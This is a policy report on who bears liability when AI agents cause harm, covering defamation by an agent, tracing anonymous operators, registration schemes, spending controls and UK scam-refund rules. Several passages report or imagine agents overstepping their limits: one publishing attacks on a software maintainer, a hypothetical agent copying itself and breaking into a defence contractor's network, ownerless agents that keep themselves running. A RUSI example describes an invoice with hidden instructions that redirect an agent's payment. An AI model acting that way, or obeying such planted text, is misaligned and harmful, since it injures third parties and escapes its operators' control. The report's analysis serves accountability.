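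Some crimes require only recklessness, meaning the person consciously ignored a serious risk. An operator who had seen an agent attack someone, and left it running unchanged, might be reckless if it attacked again.

Bills in Congress focus on developers. According to Stanciuc, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold developers liable if they did not reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. The bill would not cover a defamatory blog post. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

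### Household insurance

Many private people could pay a large judgment only through insurance. A standard US homeowner's policy covers accidental injury to other people and damage to their property. It normally covers defamation only if the homeowner has bought extra cover for what insurers call "personal injury", which includes libel and some invasions of privacy.

That extra cover usually excludes claims connected with a business and statements the policyholder knew to be false. An insurer would therefore be more likely to pay if the agent had acted on its own than if the operator had ordered the attack. If an agent deleted a stranger's files, the insurer might argue that data are not tangible property.

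Insurers have begun to exclude AI from business policies. Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation arising from generative AI. These exclusions are for commercial liability policies, but a household insurer could add its own at renewal. If a policy does not mention AI, its ordinary terms and exclusions apply. A user can ask her insurer to confirm in writing whether her policy covers harm caused by her agent.

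Even generous cover is no use to a victim who cannot find the policyholder.

### Asking a court for a name

When an agent has accounts with companies, their records may help identify who ran it. GitHub may have an email address and the IP addresses used to log in, and a model company may have payment details. Shambaugh wrote that it is impossible in practice to find out whose computer an OpenClaw agent runs on, which is too pessimistic in these cases.

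In the US, a victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order companies to hand over such records. Because the law protects anonymous speech, many courts first require the victim to produce evidence for the claim and try to notify the operator. English courts can also order companies to identify wrongdoers. An internet address often identifies only an internet provider, so the victim may need a second order against that provider. Each step adds legal fees, and companies may delete their logs in the meantime. If the operator used a throwaway email address and hid their internet address, the records may not identify them.

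Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic but did not publish them, because he did not want to start a witch hunt. He asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record.

### Name services and registered owners

Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make their owners traceable and hold operators liable, and wants platforms to be required to enforce them. Several proposals would do parts of this.

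The Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service as a project on 10 November 2026. It resembles the website names and security certificates that help people check who is behind a site. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) sees the service as a way to trace an agent to the person who launched it. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, an advocacy group, points out that California could sue OpenAI over its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face because the state knew whose agents they were. But a name service reveals little about operators who choose not to register.

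Arbel and colleagues favour compulsory registration. They distinguish "thin" identity, which links an agent's actions to a human, from "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another by finding a group of programs that pursues the same goals over time.

They imagine a household in 2030 that asks an agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because one of these programs used a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist, and the others report that they followed instructions. The number of agents involved depends on whether one counts models, copies or groups with a shared goal. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with Rathbun, which kept one name while its models and possibly its personality file changed.

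One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every program acting for it would carry a signed credential, which others could check against a public registry. A victim could then sue the A-corp without working out which copy of the program caused the harm. Agents that take significant public actions would have to act through an A-corp, and businesses and platforms would have to check the agents' credentials or risk sharing liability.

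Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary registration would fail because a stranger harmed by an agent never chose to deal with it, and so could not insist that it be registered. Agents could also give a false identity, and some businesses would rather not know who they are dealing with.

However, the A-corp could leave victims worse off in one respect. Its owner would normally lose only what she had put into it, so a victim might get only $50 if that was all the A-corp held. Today, a victim who identifies the operator can pursue everything the operator owns. Arbel and colleagues respond that courts could still hold owners liable for their own negligence, or when an A-corp has too little money, and they are open to removing the limit on owners' liability. Requiring A-corps to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance would help victims more directly, but it would make a hobby agent expensive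 to run.

### Agents with no owner

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its server and keeps running after its owner dies. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, even if its owner is out of reach. A court could likewise seize an agent's funds or software.

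This could work if the agent had money in a bank account. But a ship is a single object that has to enter a port, while someone could copy an agent's software before the court acted. A court may also be unable to seize cryptocurrency without the key.

Lopez describes an agent that copies itself to a rented server and controls its own cryptocurrency wallet, but says nobody has yet documented one. For now, a victim is much more likely to face an agent with an anonymous owner than one with no owner. If an ownerless agent runs on a rented server, the company that provides the server can switch the agent off.

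### Objections from privacy and open source

Arbel and colleagues compare their credential to a credit card. A shop can check that a card is valid, but the bank reveals the cardholder's identity only when the law requires it. Yet they also want changes in ownership publicly recorded, as with real estate. If anyone could look up an A-corp's owner, the credential would offer much less privacy than a card. A registry opened only by court order would protect privacy better, although hackers could still break into it. Registered agents would also be easier to track across websites.

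Arbel and colleagues say people acting for themselves would face no new identity checks. That may be hard to ensure, because an unregistered agent can pose as a human. If platforms risked liability for failing to detect such agents, they would have a reason to ask everyone for identification, including whistleblowers and others who need anonymity.

South Korea's experience shows the danger of identity checks. From 2007 the country required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular services, Nate and Cyworld. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, finding no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts.

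Open-source developers have another reason to object. They do not know who downloads their code, and anyone can remove a registration check from a copy. Making them legally responsible for tracing users would burden volunteers without stopping a determined operator from removing the check. But open-source maintainers also need protection from anonymous agents, as Shambaugh's case shows. Placing the duty on the person who runs the agent would avoid burdening the volunteers.

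### An open-weight model on a laptop

Suppose the next operator uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The operator runs it with OpenClaw on a laptop at home and opens a GitHub account with a throwaway email address. No company hosts the agent or the model, so no agent provider or model company has a record of what the agent did.

| Proposal | If the operator cooperates | If the operator hides |
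|---|---|---|
| Voluntary name service | The victim can trace the operator | No effect |
| Compulsory registration or an A-corp | The victim can trace the owner | Penalties apply only after someone finds the operator |
| Identity checks by server companies | No effect, since the agent runs at home | No effect |
| Identity checks by platforms | The platform knows the operator's name | The platform can block the account if it recognises the agent |
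| Seizure of the agent | A court can take its funds and software | Someone must first find the laptop or the funds |

Only the platform can do much about an operator who hides, because the agent needs somewhere to publish. GitHub's terms require a human to set up each automated account, accept responsibility for what it does and provide a valid email address, but a throwaway address is enough. GitHub could instead verify the person's identity and release it only under a court order. An agent that posed as a human would escape this check, as would one that published on a site outside the court's reach.

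Most private users would be easier to find. The shoe buyer's agent uses her own email account, card and delivery address, so a neighbour whose phone number it gives away can probably trace the agent to her. Giving an agent separate accounts and its own machine, as Rathbun's operator did, is a sensible way to protect the user's data, but it removes many of the clues that would lead a victim to the user.

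## Whether technical controls can replace legal duties

Controls that stop a bad purchase also prevent the dispute over who pays for it. They could make most legal duties on users, agent providers and banks unnecessary, but only if they stopped the harm and companies adopted them even when no law required it.

### Six failures and five controls

The table rates what each control does about each failure. "Prevents" means it stops the harm, "bounds" means it limits the damage, and "proves" means it only helps to show afterwards what happened or who was responsible. The ratings apply if the software works, shops and payment firms check the records, and the user reads what she approves.

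| Failure | Identity | Delegation record | Spending limit | User's approval | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the request | Nothing | Bounds | Bounds | Prevents | Proves |
| It spends more than the user allowed | Nothing | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Proves |
| A web page manipulates it | Nothing | Bounds | Bounds | Bounds | Proves |
| It favours its provider | Nothing | Bounds | Bounds | Nothing | Proves |
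| It harms a third party | Proves | Bounds | Nothing | Prevents | Proves |
| Nobody can trace it | Prevents | Proves | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Only six of the thirty ratings are "prevents". Three of those six concern overspending, which software can check more easily than whether a hotel suits the user or whether a commission influenced the agent's choice.

Some of the "prevents" ratings are generous. Approval would stop an agent from giving away a neighbour's phone number only if the user approved every message and noticed the number. An ID makes an agent traceable only if its operator agrees to use one. It doesn't prevent most of the other failures, because a hijacked agent still has its genuine ID.

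Limits can fail too. *Liability and Computer Security*, a 1994 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, describes thefts of smartcards from offices at the University of Trondheim in Norway. The card limits should have stopped a thief after 5,000 kroner from cash machines and 6,000 in shops, but he got 18,000. The victim got back the 7,000 above the limits without explanation.

A purchase can go wrong even when every control works. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent that plans a family holiday for $5,000. The flights it books are nonrefundable and for the wrong weekend, and the hotel is a 40-minute trip from the beach. The airline's agent also makes a counteroffer without checked bags, which the family's agent accepts. The user authorised the spending, and every company delivered what the agent ordered.

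Logs do not prevent any of the failures, and they help the user only if someone has to act on the evidence. Under US payment law, proof that an agent exceeded its limit would probably not get the user a refund. Luitel notes a similar gap in Google's AP2, whose records can show the limits the user approved but do not determine who bears the loss. Better evidence makes a liability rule easier to apply, but it does not remove the need for one.

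### Ten thousand losses of $30

Companies might not adopt even the controls that work. Suppose an agent provider has a million users, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $30 because of the agent. About 10,000 users would lose a total of $300,000 each year, but no single loss would be worth a lawsuit, since the filing fee alone could exceed $30.

Suppose also that the provider could halve these losses by spending $100,000 a year on better checks. The checks would save users $150,000, so they are worth their cost, but a provider that does not pay for the losses has little reason to buy them.

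A right to a refund would change this only if at least two-thirds of victims claimed. With fewer claims, the provider would spend less by skipping the checks and paying the refunds. The checks would save it $150,000 a year in refunds if every victim claimed, but only $15,000 if one in ten did. Many victims would not notice that they had overpaid, or would not bother to claim $30. Automatic refunds, or fines based on the total loss, would therefore give the provider a stronger incentive to run the checks.

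Some controls can spread without any law. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, give the example of SSH and IPsec, two ways of securing connections between computers. They caught on because an organisation could benefit from using them internally, without waiting for others to adopt them. A wallet company can likewise offer spending limits on its own, but delegation records depend on others adopting them too.

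### Who paid for cash machine fraud

The history of cash machines suggests that liability affects both how much security technology companies buy and what they use it for. By the early 1990s, bank customers in the US and Britain had complained of "phantom withdrawals", which were withdrawals from their accounts that they had not made.

In the US, banks bore the burden of proof when customers disputed withdrawals. When Dorothy Judd disputed withdrawals from her Citibank account, the bank insisted she must have made them. The judge held that Citibank could not claim its systems were infallible, because that claim placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her. Federal rules also required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer had committed fraud, according to *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993).

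British banks told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives had robbed them. One bank clerk issued an extra card for the account of a woman from Hastings and stole £8,600 in 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank did not believe her when she complained, and the theft came to light only because the clerk confessed.

Anderson found that US banks spent less on security than British banks, even though US banks bore the losses. British banks protected PINs with special devices called hardware security modules, while most US banks only encrypted PINs in software. He concluded that British banks wanted the modules so they could point to them when disputing customers' claims. US banks could gain only from the security itself, and most did not think it was worth the price.

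British banks nevertheless suffered more fraud, according to Anderson and Moore. In *Security Economics*, Anderson recalls that the economist Hal Varian suggested the banks became careless because the law shielded them from losses, a problem economists call moral hazard.

False claims cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year under the American rule, although British bankers had warned that a similar rule would lead to a very large number of them.

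This comparison has limits. Anderson interviewed former bank employees and criminals, and analysed statements from customers who were suing the banks and had hired him as an expert. His research is better evidence of how thieves stole money than of how much they stole in each country. The two banking systems also differed in ways other than liability.

An AI agent's provider is in roughly the same position as a bank because it runs the system and holds most of the records. If users bear the losses, the provider might adopt signed mandates mainly to prove that users approved their purchases. The number of companies that join Visa's or Mastercard's schemes is therefore a poor measure of how safe agents are.

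The evidence on false claims is less relevant to agents. A customer either made a cash withdrawal or did not, but someone who regrets buying boots can easily say her agent misunderstood her. False claims might therefore cost agent providers much more than they cost US banks, although a record of the user's original request would expose some of those claims.

### Britain's compulsory refunds for scams

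Under the UK's refund rules for bank transfer scams, in force since October 2024, the sending and receiving firms each pay half of the refund. The sending firm normally has five business days to refund the customer and may hold back up to £100. It can refuse if the customer took too little care, unless a vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

These rules replaced a voluntary code that many large banks had signed. In 2023 the signatories refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to these scams. Other firms refunded only 17%, not counting TSB, a bank with its own refund guarantee. The voluntary code had helped many victims, but only those whose bank had signed it.

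The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the new rules, commissioned an evaluation from Frontier Economics. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023. The share of all losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%. These losses include some that the rules do not cover, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges.

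Firms refunded a larger share of the claims that met the rules, returning 88% of the money, or £316 million, over the 18 months to March 2026 (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). They rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless.

The table shows Frontier's estimates of the yearly benefits and costs.

| Effect | £ million per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in the scams that the rules cover | +73 |
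| Payment firms' extra costs for prevention, claims and reporting | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **+17 to +29** |
| Likely fall in scams that victims have not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rules caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit with these two effects** | **−4 to +8** |

Frontier still thinks the net benefit is likely to be positive, because scams would probably have increased without the rules. But the rules applied to all firms at once, so Frontier had no comparison group and relied partly on the pattern of changes across firms. Fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest, and firms outside the old code were more likely to make major improvements. One of these firms called the refund rules "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls, which included holding risky payments and monitoring incoming ones.

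The regulator had also been publishing the largest banks' fraud figures since October 2023. Firms mainly used the figures to compare themselves with others, and few changed their controls as a result. The threat of having to pay seems to have been a much stronger incentive than publicity.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence that the refund rules have made customers reckless or driven firms out of the market, both of which some critics had predicted.

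### Applying the refund rules to agents

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent pays him. The refund rules cover businesses this small, but their definition of a scam refers to deceiving "a consumer", and the fraudster deceived only software.

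The evidence from bank transfer scams applies well here, apart from the legal wording. A bank can delay a suspicious payment to an unfamiliar account whether a person or an agent made it, and it has more reason to do so if it would have to refund the money.

The evidence does not apply well to an agent's own mistakes, because there is no fraudster for the bank to detect. The UK rules also exclude disputes about the quality, delivery or terms of goods. The agent's provider could do more to prevent the agent's mistakes, so a refund rule would have to make the provider pay.

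The equal split between the two payment firms is a useful precedent. Receiving firms had generally not paid for these scams before, and their new liability gave them a reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use. A rule for agents could likewise make the provider pay a share. If only banks paid, the provider would have little reason to improve the agent. Some people Frontier consulted made a similar complaint about online platforms and telecoms companies, which do not share the cost of refunds even though many scams start there. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) warns that without further reform, losses from purchases by AI may systematically fall on users and payment firms instead of those who design and deploy the systems.

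Fraudsters may also move to payments that the rules do not cover. Frontier found that international scams had increased but could not tell how much of the increase the rules had caused. A thief who controls an agent could have it pay in cryptocurrency for the same reason.

UK authorities are considering changes. The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests the refund rules might indicate how regulators could allocate losses from agent payment fraud. HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation that closed on 6 October 2026, asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need updating for payments by agents. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

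### Combining controls with law

One middle position is to give companies legal credit for using approved controls. The AI AGENT Act, for example, would create a presumption that certified providers comply with their duties.

Wagman cites a stronger version from the history of payments. When the card industry introduced chips, it made whichever party had not adopted them bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. A similar rule for agents could make a shop bear the loss if it accepts an order without checking the user's signed limits. If the shop checks them and the order complies, the loss would fall on the provider or the user.

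Wagman also argues that private standards are weak on liability because every company involved wants someone else to pay. The chip rule was a private standard too, but the card networks could impose it through their contracts with banks. Nobody has such contracts with every agent provider, and a neighbour whose phone number an agent gives away has no contract with any provider.

Legal credit can also reward the wrong companies, as certificates for websites did. Anderson and Moore cite a study in which about 3% of all websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those certified by one large vendor. A regulator could reduce this problem by testing certified agents itself and withdrawing the credit from providers whose agents fail too often.

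Another proposal would require providers to keep logs and give users access to them. Warner's bill would do this for the provider's own records, but Luitel points out that the bill does not expressly require a verifiable link to the records of the shop and the payment service. Such a link would matter more if an agent moved $40,000 or requested a prescription refill than if it bought a $30 shirt.

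Access to the log may not be enough. Anderson describes the case of Norma Hendy, whom prosecutors accused of stealing from a colleague through a cash machine. The bank said that nobody could have made the withdrawal without the colleague's card and PIN, but it refused to disclose its security manuals and audit reports, and the court acquitted her. Anderson concludes that designers of systems meant to provide evidence should assume that a hostile expert will examine them in detail. In a serious dispute, the user's expert should therefore be able to check how the provider produced the log. If the provider cannot produce a log, the court could presume that the user's account is correct, much as courts presume a defect under the EU's Product Liability Directive when a company withholds evidence. Courts would also need to order access for third parties, since Warner's bill gives them no access.

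The law could also set default limits. Every new agent might start with a low cap on total spending and need its user's approval before doing anything irreversible, until the user changed those settings. This would protect people who never open the settings. A bank or wallet company could also apply the cap to a self-hosted agent's payment credential.

A default spending cap is difficult to set. If it is too low for a train ticket, many users will raise or remove it on the first day. A fixed amount also becomes outdated. US law set the $50 limit on a debit card user's loss in 1978, and it would be roughly $250 today if it had risen with prices. Inflation has helped consumers by reducing the real value of that limit, but it would make a spending cap more restrictive every year.

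Wagman would combine technical controls with legal duties. The signed mandate would include the user's priorities and conditions, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Legal rules would set in advance who pays when an agent breaks the mandate, and would require the provider to serve the user's interests. In the holiday booking, the condition on nonrefundable purchases could have stopped the agent from booking the flights, and the liability rule would determine who pays for the badly located hotel.

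### Do early rules freeze poor standards?

Opponents of new duties argue that laws written now could lock in poor technology. Strong customer authentication, the requirement to confirm a payment with two kinds of proof, supports their case. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that this requirement was designed for payments by humans, and considers it poorly suited to agents that make many payments on their own. The UK government had already decided to move the authentication requirements from legislation to the FCA's rulebook, which is easier to change. Linklaters' *UK to future proof payment services* reports that the government now plans to do the same with other payment rules.

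Agent payment standards are also still competing. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that all four global card schemes have launched frameworks, and that shops must choose among standards before the market settles. If lawmakers required one standard in 2026, they could pick the wrong one.

But waiting can also do harm. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* says a UK government plan identifies uncertainty over liability, consent and fraud as a material barrier to adopting AI in financial services. Early rules can also help a technology spread. The Payments Association's *The rise of agentic AI payments* credits regulators' rules for the success in Europe of open banking, which lets customers share their bank data with other companies, and says privately developed protocols in the US have spread more slowly. The association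 is a trade body and compares only two regions, but its members would have to follow such rules, which makes its support for them somewhat more credible.

The law is much less likely to freeze standards if it specifies who pays and lets companies choose their controls. The UK refund rules did not tell firms which fraud models to use, and firms chose different ones. Warner's bill is also flexible about technology. It would have NIST identify open protocols for delegating authority to agents and recording their actions, or develop standards where none exist.

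Small providers have a stronger objection to compulsory certification than to refunds. If certification costs $100,000 a year, it adds 10 cents per user for a provider with a million users, but $20 per user for one with 5,000. Refund costs, by contrast, depend on the number of users. If each of the 5,000 users has a 1% chance of losing $30 in a year, the small provider can expect to refund $1,500.

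Rare large losses are harder for a small provider to absorb. If one hijacked agent emptied a $5,000 account, the refund would cost more than three years of ordinary claims. Such a provider would need insurance, or a cap on what it owes for each claim. Frontier found that most UK payment firms could absorb the cost of refunds in the short term, but the burden was greater for some. It could not yet tell how the rules would affect competition.
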